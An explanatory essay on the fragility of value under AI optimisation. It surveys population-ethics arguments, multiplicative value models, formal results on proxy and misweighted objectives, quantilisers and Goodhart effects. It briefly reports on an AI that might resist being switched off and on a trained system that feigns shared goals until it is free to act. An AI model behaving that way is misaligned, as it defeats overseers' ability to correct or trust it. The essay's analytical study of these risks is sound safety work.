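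MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is a "common-sense utopia". At any time it has a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with no war or environmental destruction and minimal suffering among animals and digital beings. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a forum summary of their essay, compares getting this world for certain with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They intuitively strongly prefer the certain utopia, which would make it worth more than a tenth of the best future, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

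One reason is that such a pleasant world could easily contain a huge moral mistake that nobody living there noticed. Population ethics, the study of how to value populations of different sizes, has several examples. On the total view, the best future might have a vast number of people with comparatively modest lives, so a small population of very happy people would miss nearly all the available value. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive threshold, so the vast population could be the one that misses nearly all the value.

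People could also make mistakes in either direction about digital minds. If people own these minds as they own software today, the minds could be much worse off than they might have been. If the minds have full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that for many of these choices, no option is safe on most reasonable moral views.

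Errors about time can also be very expensive. Suppose future leaders give each year 2% less weight than the one before, although every year really matters equally. They would accept a benefit of one unit next year in return for losing half a unit in every year from two centuries on, because at their discount rate all those losses add up to only about 0.44 units. Over a million years, the true loss is about half a million units. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar example but start the losses after about 150 years. This is slightly too early, since at 2% the losses would still outweigh the benefit.)

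None of these mistakes requires a powerful optimiser, and reasonable people today hold most of the views that could lead to them. Yudkowsky removed something that nearly everyone values, while Moorhouse and MacAskill vary the answers to questions on which people already disagree. If they are right, an ordinary person's values might be enough to lose most of the future's value, even without a change to our evolutionary history.

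### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw can do so much damage because the value of the future may come from multiplying fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. They compare this to an individual life. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money can still be far from the best life if they have severe depression.

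In their toy model, each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. A footnote in the Forethought edition uses the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but the single score of 0.03 reduces the product to 0.021.

With five factors, the average score is still 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of just 0.034, one at the 99.9th about 0.48, and one at the 99.99th, the usual mark for the best feasible future, about 0.64. Measured against 0.64, only about 0.6% of the random futures are mostly great.

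The model shows how a product behaves, but it isn't evidence that the future's value is a product. The scores are also guesses. If each of the five factors typically scored 0.9, the product would be about 0.59, close to the 0.64. A society that had already ended slavery and extreme poverty might well do better than random on the rest.

Independence matters just as much. If one common cause gave all five factors the same random score, the expected value would be one sixth, more than five times what it is with independent scores, even though no individual factor has improved. Moorhouse made this point himself in the discussion of the forum summary. It matters for process fragility because a process that tends to get everything right or everything wrong does much better in this model than one with the same average quality but independent errors.

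Other critics accepted the multiplication but questioned what follows from it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued that if value is the product of numerous factors, fixing some will still leave many others wrong. We might raise the future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum, which is ten times better but still almost nothing. He thought much more is at stake in worlds where value is robust and some process gets things right systematically, so we should concentrate on preventing disasters there. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. He agreed with Shulman if there are a hundred, but thought that if there are only five, we might sometimes be able to fix the one a society would otherwise get wrong. Shulman's argument is about where to put our efforts, so it leaves open whether value is fragile.

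The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* extends the multiplication to hundreds of factors and suggests that we could then expect the future to have only about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. In the random model, about 66 factors are enough to bring the expected value down to 10⁻²⁰ of a perfect future, but almost no futures in that model come close to perfect. With 66 factors, even the future at the 99.99th percentile is worth only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of a perfect one. The expected value is therefore about 0.3% of the best *feasible* future, which is still a very large loss but far smaller than a drop to 10⁻²⁰.

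The same post objects that scores between 0 and 1 rule out futures that are worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. This seems right, and it is hard to fix, because if scores could be negative, two terrible factors would multiply to make a good future. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they considered them unimportant or very unlikely. But a model that counts only missing goods will understate the damage from an error that creates something bad.

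### Which moral views are fussy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill also make an argument that doesn't depend on multiplication. They call a moral view "fussy" if it makes mostly-great futures very unlikely, say less than 1%, given that humanity survives and people try no harder than today to bring about the very best outcomes. An "easygoing" view makes such futures fairly common. They consider the main views of how value could grow with resources, and find that nearly all of them are fussy.

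#### Views without a ceiling

On the simplest view, value is linear in resources, so twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism is an example. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, if nobody put the other galaxies to good use.

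Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better than nearly all the others, so even a civilisation that reached all the galaxies would need to devote most of its resources to almost exactly the right thing. Their evidence is rather thin. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people may not be able to judge such ratios, and an experience that is twice as intense isn't necessarily worth twice as much.

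Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention a possible way to avoid this problem. A utilitarian might care most about the chance of creating infinite value and would try the most promising methods first, so extra resources would bring diminishing returns. But they think this view would still be very fussy, because the future would have to aim at something highly specific and unusual.

#### Views with a ceiling

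Linear views have the uncomfortable implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. One response is that value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this view usually isn't easygoing, although it sounds that way.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, humanity probably contributes only a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually flattens out is almost a straight line, so in practice the view ranks human futures much as a linear view does.

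If the limit applies only to the difference that humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Let g be the amount of good in the future and b the amount of bad, and let one unit of good be a common-sense utopia around a single star. A view could limit the goods and bads separately:

value = g ÷ (1 + g) − b ÷ (1 + b)

The formula is only an illustration, but it follows their reasoning. A single common-sense utopia with nothing bad in it has a value of ½, half the maximum. Suppose instead that humanity settles all 10²² stars it can reach, and that one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad. The first term is almost exactly 1, but the bad part amounts to one star's worth, so the second term is ½ and the future's value is just under ½. With a million stars' worth of bad, which is still only one part in 10¹⁶, almost all the value is lost. On this view, a future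 needs relatively little good to be valuable, but it must be almost entirely free of bad things.

Alternatively, a view could subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the limit:

value = (g − b) ÷ (1 + g − b), when g is at least as large as b

The civilisation with one bad part in 10²² now scores almost 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this view is easygoing, but they think it has serious problems. If a million galaxies of terrible things were exactly balanced by enough good elsewhere, the total would be zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would raise the value to ½, so the whole future would count as mostly great. It seems strange for so small an addition to make so much difference. If the view has no lower limit, or a very low one, it could also imply that human extinction is preferable, because even a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large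 chance of an excellent one.

#### How strong is the argument?

In the discussion of the forum summary, a commenter called OscarD raised a serious difficulty for the version that limits goods and bads separately, since it isn't clear what the view should count. If the unit is a whole life, a happy life that includes a few headaches counts as one good. If the unit is a moment, every headache adds to the total of bads, and no realistic civilisation could pass the test. The figure of one part in 10²² would then depend on the choice of unit, which few people have ever made.

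OscarD suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. One more happy galaxy would then hardly change the total, so the view avoids the sudden jump. MacAskill agreed that it avoids the jump and noted that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this type. But MacAskill objected that the value of one part of the world would depend on what exists elsewhere, and that the view would probably make near-term extinction look very good. OscarD accepted these points and said he leaned towards the total view anyway.

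Each easygoing view has a drawback, but so do the fussy ones. Someone who finds it absurd to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of something better could treat this as evidence against linear views. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that our intuitions about utopia are unreliable. They compare this to how people expect to be content once they reach a goal, then get used to it and want more. A similar mistake could explain why a utopia looks closer to the best possible future than it is. But people who get used to good fortune may also come to undervalue it, so the comparison doesn't show which judgement to trust.

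Moorhouse and MacAskill reject a simple average over the views we find plausible, because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on each view. In their example, they have equal confidence in three views, on which a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. The average is about 0.53, which is easygoing. They illustrate the problem with the 1920s, when astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone who averaged in this way would have had to cut the weight of the unlimited view to less than a billionth of what it had been, just because there turned out to be more room for value. The methods they prefer give fussy views more influence, although they say that such comparisons are too difficult to support strong conclusions.

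Moorhouse also describes some easygoing positions that he considers "not totally doomed". For instance, someone might care mainly that their own part of the universe goes well and that people elsewhere avoid anything morally repugnant. Leaving out one of that person's values in a distant galaxy would matter very little to them. Many people's values may be closer to this than to adding up value across 20 billion galaxies.

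If a fussy view is correct, leaving out a value can do less damage than it seems to, because the future would probably have lost most of its attainable value anyway. MacAskill guesses that a surviving humanity would get less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If so, an agent that left out consciousness would destroy nearly all the value we could realistically have expected, but that loss would be less than 10% of what was attainable.

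## What do mathematical models show about incomplete or misweighted values?

In the ten-good examples, the damage from an omission depended on the choice of formula. A mathematical model can show more generally when an omission leads to disaster. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an early model of this type, in which a human can change the world only through a powerful robot and can tell the robot about only some of the things she values.

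### A robot with an incomplete list

The model represents the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about, such as health or friendship. Her utility rises whenever one attribute increases and the others stay the same. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they can't all keep rising, and each has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until it has maximized a proxy for her utility that depends on only some of the attributes.

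If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not have been final.

The proof works only if lowering any attribute frees some resources, so the model assumes the same competition for resources that Yudkowsky's argument needs.

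Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worked example is a system that recommends videos and posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement quality are both 2 and diversity and wellbeing are both 6, a total of 16, and that no amount can fall below zero. If the system reduces diversity and wellbeing at the same rate, the total first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four amounts are 5. The system continues past this point because the proxy can still rise, and it ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 and the other two at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. In the simulation by Zhuang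 and Hadfield-Menell, utility also rose, levelled off and then fell, and every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy eventually made things worse.

An attribute at its floor isn't always a disaster, but the paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. For any level of utility, however terrible, the robot will eventually push utility to that level or below if at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor. This is true of every incomplete proxy if and only if the problem meets a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

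To see why, consider all the possible states whose utility is at least the chosen level. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the robot can start from that state and trade a little of a missing attribute for a little of a counted one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the group, so its utility must be below the chosen level. Utility then stays below that level as the robot keeps raising the proxy score.

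Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, along with some technical assumptions, are enough for compactness. If each extra unit of a counted attribute brings less benefit than the last for the resources it uses, the robot will eventually make trades that the human would refuse.

This result depends heavily on the low floor. In the ten-good example with square roots, each good had a floor of zero, and leaving one out lost about 5% of the value, however hard the agent optimised. For the loss to be unlimited, an attribute must be able to get so bad that no amount of the others makes up for it. Freedom from suffering could plausibly be like this, because an agent that ignored suffering might create enormous amounts of it. Variety seems to have a floor of zero, because it is hard to see how a world could have less than no variety.

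### When does the omission make things worse than they are now?

The philosopher Sven Neth accepts the result about floors but doesn't think compactness explains when proxies fail. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

His example has two goods, x for happiness and y for beauty. Utility is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that cares only about happiness raises x to about 4.25 and lets y fall to zero. If the world started with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so the agent improves the world despite destroying all the beauty. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the world will end up worse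 than it began.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Someone who thinks that nothing could be worse than an empty universe has such a function, and Neth points out that optimising an incomplete proxy can still harm things that person values. His example rescales utility to run from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states. Compactness then fails, but the agent makes the same choices and the human regrets them just as much.

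Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state that is best by the true utility function, at least one missing attribute is above its floor. An agent that optimises the proxy then can't reach the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some missing attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state in which it sits at its floor is worse than today. The agent then eventually makes the world worse than it is now.

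In the ten-good example, if value is the sum of square roots, the best state without one of the goods scores 3 and the best state overall scores 3.16. Actual Balance therefore holds only if the present world already scores above 3, about 95% of the maximum. If value is the geometric mean, any state without one of the goods scores zero, so Actual Balance holds for any world that has at least a little of every good.

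Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that today's world is reasonably well-rounded, so reducing an important attribute to its minimum would probably do more harm than gains elsewhere could make up for. This argument is most plausible when the agent has roughly today's resources. If the agent could settle billions of galaxies, someone who values goods additively might accept losing one good in return for vastly more of the others. The future would then be better than the present, but it could still be far worse than what the agent could have produced with complete values.

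Neth also says that these results show where an optimising agent ends up in the long run, but not how quickly it gets there. Using a proxy can help for some time before it becomes harmful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied only what Neth calls subset proxies, which ignore some attributes completely. A proxy could instead include every attribute but weight them wrongly. For example, someone who doesn't know how much two goods matter might add them up. A proxy could also measure something that is only correlated with what we value, as citation counts are with good research. The balance conditions therefore don't show how much harm comes from caring about everything in slightly the wrong proportions.

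### Nearly right in almost every case

Cross and colleagues consider proxies that include every attribute. In their scenario, researchers train a powerful agent and test whether its value function is close enough to human values. If it passes, they deploy it and it optimises the world. Cross and colleagues ask whether an agent with ruinous values could pass.

In this model, an optimiser is defined by how it changes the probabilities of different worlds. Every world starts with some probability, and an optimiser with no power leaves these probabilities unchanged. As its power grows, the expected score on its own value function never falls. With unlimited power, it puts almost all the probability on worlds that score close to the maximum.

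A proxy is catastrophic if unlimited power brings expected human value down to the level of the worst available world, for every optimiser that fits the definition and every set of starting probabilities. Cross and colleagues also define partial catastrophe, in which human value always ends up at or below some chosen level η. Both definitions are relative to the available worlds, so a "catastrophic" proxy does little harm if the worst of them is only slightly unpleasant.

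#### A finite number of worlds

Their first framework has a finite number of worlds, and the researchers' test limits the share of worlds on which the agent and the humans may disagree. The railway example belongs to this framework, with these values:

| Setting of the switches | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
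| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about one setting in four, so it passes any test that allows 25% disagreement. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans consider no world perfect, a test rules out every catastrophic proxy only if it allows no disagreement.

They also prove a more encouraging result for people who would be fully satisfied with many different worlds. For these people, a catastrophic proxy has to misjudge every perfect world as well as the worst one, because otherwise some optimisers would choose a perfect world. If 100,000 out of a million settings were perfect, the agent would have to be wrong about at least 100,001 of them. This matches the contrast between fussy and easygoing moral views, since people with easygoing views would be satisfied with many more worlds. But if the agent rates the crash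 as highly as the perfect settings, it may still choose the crash, depending on how it breaks ties.

How strongly the agent optimises also matters a great deal. One optimiser that fits Cross and colleagues' definition multiplies the starting probability of each world by e^(k × score), where k is the agent's power, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The table below applies this rule to the four railway settings, all equally likely at the start, and to a million settings with human values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, plus one crash that humans value at 0 and the agent values at 1. The spread of values is invented.

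| Optimising power k | Expected human value, four settings | Expected human value, about a million settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 200 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

With a million settings, the rare mistake has almost no effect at first, and at a power of 50 the agent achieves nearly the best value possible. But the agent ranks the crash above everything else, so with enough power it finds and chooses it. Someone who observed the agent only up to a power of 50 would see steady improvement and might conclude that more power was safe.

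#### A spike in a smooth world

In the second framework, the worlds form a continuous space, like all the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Cross and colleagues allow small errors everywhere but require larger ones to be rare. For instance, the agent's score might have to be within 0.01 of the human value on all but a millionth of the worlds. They prove that a catastrophic proxy can always meet both limits, however strict, as long as the limits are above zero.

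The proof constructs a proxy value function for the agent. It starts with the human value function and trims it slightly at the top and bottom, so that it never quite reaches 0 or 1. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the world humans rate worst, and a narrow dip to 0 elsewhere so that the proxy uses the whole scale. The agent disagrees with humans by more than the allowed margin only inside the spike and the dip, and the construction can make both narrow enough to pass the test. The agent's favourite world is at the top of the spike, so it is the world humans like least.

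Cross and colleagues say the spike isn't particularly natural, but it can be wider than the word suggests. In a space with ten dimensions, a box a quarter as wide as the space in every direction takes up less than a millionth of the volume. Researchers who test worlds at random can therefore rarely encounter a broad region of serious error, and real worlds have far more than ten dimensions.

The earlier guarantee that an agent loses at most 2ε doesn't apply here, because it requires small errors in every available world and this test permits a few large ones. A powerful agent searches all the worlds for the highest score, so it is likely to find the worlds it scores too highly, even if a random sample would almost never include them.

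### Caring about everything at the wrong rates

In the third framework, the agent cares about exactly the same attributes as humans and always prefers more of each. It can differ from humans only in how it trades them off. Cross and colleagues call its value function a tradeoff proxy.

Suppose there are two goods, a and b, whose amounts can't be negative or add up to more than 1. Humans value the world at 2a + b, so their best outcome is to produce only a, which gives a value of 2. The agent maximises a + 2b, so it produces only b, and humans get a value of 1. Measured from zero, that is half the attainable value, even though the agent values both goods.

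No tradeoff proxy could do worse in this example. Since the agent values both goods, it won't waste resources, and it will always end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where increasing one good requires reducing the other. Here the frontier is the line a + b = 1. The lowest human value on this line is 1, and the worst state overall, with none of either good, isn't on it. Cross and colleagues prove more generally that, in worlds with limited attributes, a tradeoff proxy can guarantee a human value of η or lower if and only if some point on the frontier has a human value that low.

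So caring about everything helps only to the extent that the states on the frontier are good. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. One point on the frontier has the most meals possible and no satisfaction, and some value function that increases with both goods ranks this point highest. A proxy can bring about the worst available state only if that state is also on the frontier. This happens when the set of possible states has certain shapes, such as a diamond whose opposite corners each have the most of one good and the least of the other, but they consider this unusual.

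An agent that ignored *a* completely would also put everything into *b* and leave humans with 1. In this example, omitting a good has the same result as badly misweighting it, but the results differ when the misweighting is small. Suppose that all true values are positive or zero, and that the agent's score for every available world is between one and R times that world's true value, once both use the same scale. Then the world the agent chooses is worth at least 1/R as much as the best one. This is because the agent scores its choice at least as high as the best world, and scores the best world no lower than that world's true value. The true value of the chosen world is at least its score divided by R.

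If the agent's weights are at most 10% too high relative to one another, R is 1.1 and the loss can't exceed about 9%. If humans value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b, R is 4, because the agent gives a half the weight humans do and b twice the weight. The loss could be up to 75%, though it is actually 50%. If the agent omits a, no finite R works, because a world with only a is valuable to humans and worth nothing to the agent. Omitting a value is therefore an infinitely large error in relative weight, and modest errors are much safer.

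This guarantee requires a bounded error across every available world, so similar-looking weights are not enough. In the two-good example where true value was the square root of a product, an agent that added the goods with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lost all the value, because it gave a substantial score to a world without b that humans scored at zero. The spike breaks the guarantee in the same way, by giving a worthless world the highest score.

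### Existence is not likelihood

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that proving catastrophic proxies exist doesn't show that they are likely. They expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. If training produced the spike once in a billion attempts and was otherwise nearly perfect, the process loss would be tiny, even though the content loss in that one case would be total. The theorem would also hold if training produced a spike every time.

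Marklund and colleagues get closer to an answer about likelihood by assuming a probability distribution over human values and asking how much information a designer must supply to keep a highly capable agent safe. In their simplest case, each possible outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of all the others. The designer also doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. A description of one safe outcome is therefore not enough, because that outcome may turn out to be unattainable. The designer has to supply what amounts to a long contingency plan. The minimum is

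bits needed ≥ D ÷ p

where p is the probability that a capable agent can attain any particular outcome, and D measures how far the success rate we want exceeds the rate we would get by chance.

As an invented example, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent can attain any given outcome with a probability of one in a million, and we want a safe result half the time. D is then about 4, so the designer has to supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easily done. Marklund and colleagues reach an impractically large figure for an AI that writes and runs a company's software because they assume much more extreme conditions. They suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

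The assumption of independence matters even more. It means that the agent can infer nothing about one outcome from learning about another. An agent that learned people hate one train crash would not know whether they hate a crash on the next track. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, where the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the amount of information could still be enormous, because outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so grouping doesn't shorten the contingency plan.

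This extension is still a harsh assumption about human values. A few general facts, such as that people want to stay alive and dislike pain, apply to a huge range of situations, however different they look. The theorem shows that catastrophe is very likely when values have almost no structure an agent can learn. It doesn't establish that human values are like that, and whether trained systems learn the structure of human values is an empirical question.

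### Agents that optimise less

Nearly all these results assume an agent with almost unlimited power, so one possible remedy is to limit how hard it optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law for an agent that balances its proxy score against staying close to harmless default behaviour. Provided that some default behaviours are sometimes better than others, then however little information about human values the designer can supply, some proxy and some moderate level of optimisation will do better on average than acting with no information. In the million-setting railway example, too, the best results come at a moderate power.

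Stopping at the right moment is difficult, however. In what Neth calls "chill optimization", people let an agent optimise the best proxy they have, stop it when things start to get worse, and try again with a better proxy. They can do this without measuring everything they value, but they have to notice when things are getting worse, which is hard if the damage is delayed or affects something nobody can measure. They also need to know whether the agent caused the decline, and an AI might resist being switched off.

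Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied two other remedies in their model. If the robot keeps every missing attribute unchanged, any increase in a suitably chosen proxy is a real improvement. Alternatively, the human can keep replacing the proxy, each time listing the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up. If she combines the two methods and lets the robot trade only between the most and least important attributes at each step, the world approaches the best possible state. Neth objects that the human would have to measure the attributes she left out, and people often use proxies because they can't.

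#### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser as an agent that limits its own optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes a maximiser that is tasked with making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it crashes the market. A quantiliser with the same goal would start from a base distribution, such as the trades human professionals typically make. It would rank these trades by expected profit, then pick one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution.

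If q is 0.1, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This gives a bound on harm:

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ expected cost of the base distribution ÷ q

The bound applies to any measure of harm that can't be negative, even if nobody thought to include that harm in the agent's goal. If ordinary traders cause a crash once in 100,000 trades, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 10,000. Without more information about the hidden harm, no other method can guarantee a better score for the same limit on expected harm.

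In the railway example with a million settings, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% chooses the crash once in 10,000 times. Its expected human value is about 0.895, compared with 0.9 for the best setting and 0 for a maximiser. A quantiliser can therefore remove almost all the danger from rare errors like the spike while losing little value.

Quantilisers are a better defence against a rare error than against an omission that affects every option the agent prefers. In the two-good example, an agent that ignored one good still lost about 59% of the value on average when it picked at random from the top tenth of splits, because all of those splits contain very little of the ignored good. The bound gives no protection here either. A random split of the budget already loses about 21% of the value, and the bound allows ten times that, which is more than the total value.

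Quantilisers also have a built-in limit on what they can achieve. If only one human action in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser needs a q of about a billionth to have a good chance of finding it, and it could then make a hidden disaster a billion times as likely as in the base distribution. Repeated choices cause a similar problem. An agent that picks separately from the top tenth at each of ten steps could make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. One participant in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter also said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

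#### How large the errors can get

Developers of chatbots already use a milder limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to score well on a reward function learned from people's judgements, and subtract a penalty if its behaviour moves too far from the original model's. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) investigated when this penalty is enough in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

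Kwa and colleagues found that whether a penalty for departing from the original model preserves real value depends on how often the reward function makes extremely large errors. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning huge ones are very rare, a weak enough penalty lets the model achieve as much real value as one likes. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning huge ones are more common, some models can earn unlimited reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might not, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

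## Do errors in learned values behave like omissions?

The models of incomplete values describe a designer who writes a list and leaves something off it. Developers now mostly train AI systems on examples, and a trained system may get values wrong in a different way. In her 2019 essay, Katja Grace compared listing human values but forgetting consciousness to describing a face but forgetting the nostrils. She contrasted this with a machine that has learned from many photographs. It is imperfect too, but most of the faces it produces look very much like faces.

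### The missing nose

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, developed the comparison. She pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples move one component of value to zero, and she found it odd to call value fragile for that reason. Human faces would be fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But trained systems hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace printed eight computer-generated faces, without cherry-picking, from the website This Person Does Not Exist. She wrote that almost none of the site's faces were obviously misshapen.

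Grace thought that leaving out boredom when writing down human values from memory was a mistake like a child's leaving out the nose when drawing a face from memory. She guessed that writing down values had seemed closer to the actual plan for AI in 2009, and that people had kept the conclusion that value is fragile without updating it for machines that learn.

In the two-good example, shifting the weights from an even split to 0.6 and 0.4 lost 2% of the value, while leaving out a good lost all of it. Grace expects most of a trained system's errors to be the kind that lose little value. She also wrote that she didn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. Would it be a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy? The mathematical models supply some examples, such as an agent that adds two goods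 when their true value is a product, but they don't show that training on human examples would produce such an agent.

Grace used d for the distance between the values that developers train for and the values they get. One reason d won't be zero is that the system learns from a limited number of examples, and more data reduces this part of the error. She also acknowledged a much worse possibility, that training might produce a system that has other goals, understands its situation and pretends to share ours until it is free to act. A commenter on her 2019 essay had explained that such a system's goals could be completely different from ours, because it behaves well in training whatever its goals are, so training no longer corrects them. The face analogy doesn't cover this case, because an image generator has no reason to hide its bad faces.

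Another commenter pointed out that human behaviour reveals little about some of the questions that could matter most in the long run, whereas photographs of faces nearly always show noses. For example, an AI that learned its values by observing people might not learn whether to accept person-affecting views in population ethics, on which creating an extra happy person doesn't in itself make the world better. The commenter thought that developers would have to add assumptions about which human choices express values and which are mistakes, and that these assumptions might leave out something important. A system could therefore learn ordinary kindness very accurately and still lack values it needs to guide the settlement of other galaxies. On the fussy moral views described earlier, that gap could cause a great loss of value.

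### Could anyone check that the concepts match?

In a comment on Grace's 2019 essay, John Wentworth warned that outcomes a machine treats as similar may look very different to a person. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning seems very good at learning which things are similar. Any simple mathematical rule for recognising speech or objects would be fragile, yet trained systems recognise both well.

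Shah expected people to object by pointing to adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that a trained system misclassifies although a person would not be fooled. He blamed the training data. A system that learns only from collections of images picks up patterns that help it predict but aren't the ones people care about. He expected a system with much richer experience, such as one that could also touch and hear things and see how the world responded to its actions, to form concepts closer to ours. He didn't claim to know what data would teach a system human values, partly because it wasn't clear to him what people value.

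Wentworth thought Shah had just described the problem. A system can predict extremely well with concepts that aren't ours, and better prediction doesn't guarantee that its concepts will match ours more closely. He accepted that a vision system with richer data would probably learn a concept of trees that people would recognise as their own, but he didn't expect the same for values. He would have been more hopeful if someone had a reliable way to check that a machine's concept matched a human one, because he thought such a method would work for values as well as trees.

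It turned out that Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted to know what anyone could verify. Another participant objected that the aim is for the world to survive, and that evidence about what will probably happen is useful even if it falls short of verification. Wentworth answered with the example of an engineer responsible for the safety of the largest bridge ever built. An assistant tells her that millions of earlier bridges stayed up, so a bigger version of the standard design probably will too. She would still refuse to build it without simulations, because a record-breaking bridge may fail in ways smaller ones don't.

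Shah's question is the right one for estimating process fragility, because process loss is an average over the values that training might produce, and we need to know which of those are likely. Someone deciding whether to hand over irreversible power has good reason to ask for more, as Wentworth did. His point also affects the estimate, because if nobody can check the match directly, people have to judge a system by samples of its behaviour, which may not include a rare but ruinous error.

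### The most face-like image

Nate Soares of MIRI replied briefly to Grace's 2022 essay. He asked people to wake him when "the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

An image generator produces pictures that resemble its training data, rather than searching for the most face-like picture. An agent with learned values may instead compare the available options and take the one with the highest score. To test the analogy for such an agent, one would need to take a system that scores pictures for how face-like they are and search for the picture with the highest score.

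Researchers had already run searches of this sort to find out what parts of an image-recognition network respond to. They adjusted an image step by step until the chosen part responded as strongly as possible. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah and colleagues explained that this method alone doesn't really work, because it produces something like an optical illusion for the network, full of noise and meaningless fine patterns. To get recognisable pictures, researchers had to add constraints that kept the image close to natural ones.

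One of Grace's defenders tried a different test with StyleGAN2-ADA, a generator that turns random numbers into faces. He set all the numbers to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary human face. But this test finds a typical face, and Soares had asked about the highest-scoring one. A critic illustrated the difference with essays. The most probable essay under a language model is a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated over and over. Getting an excellent essay requires a measure of quality that stays accurate when a writer tries very hard to score well on it.

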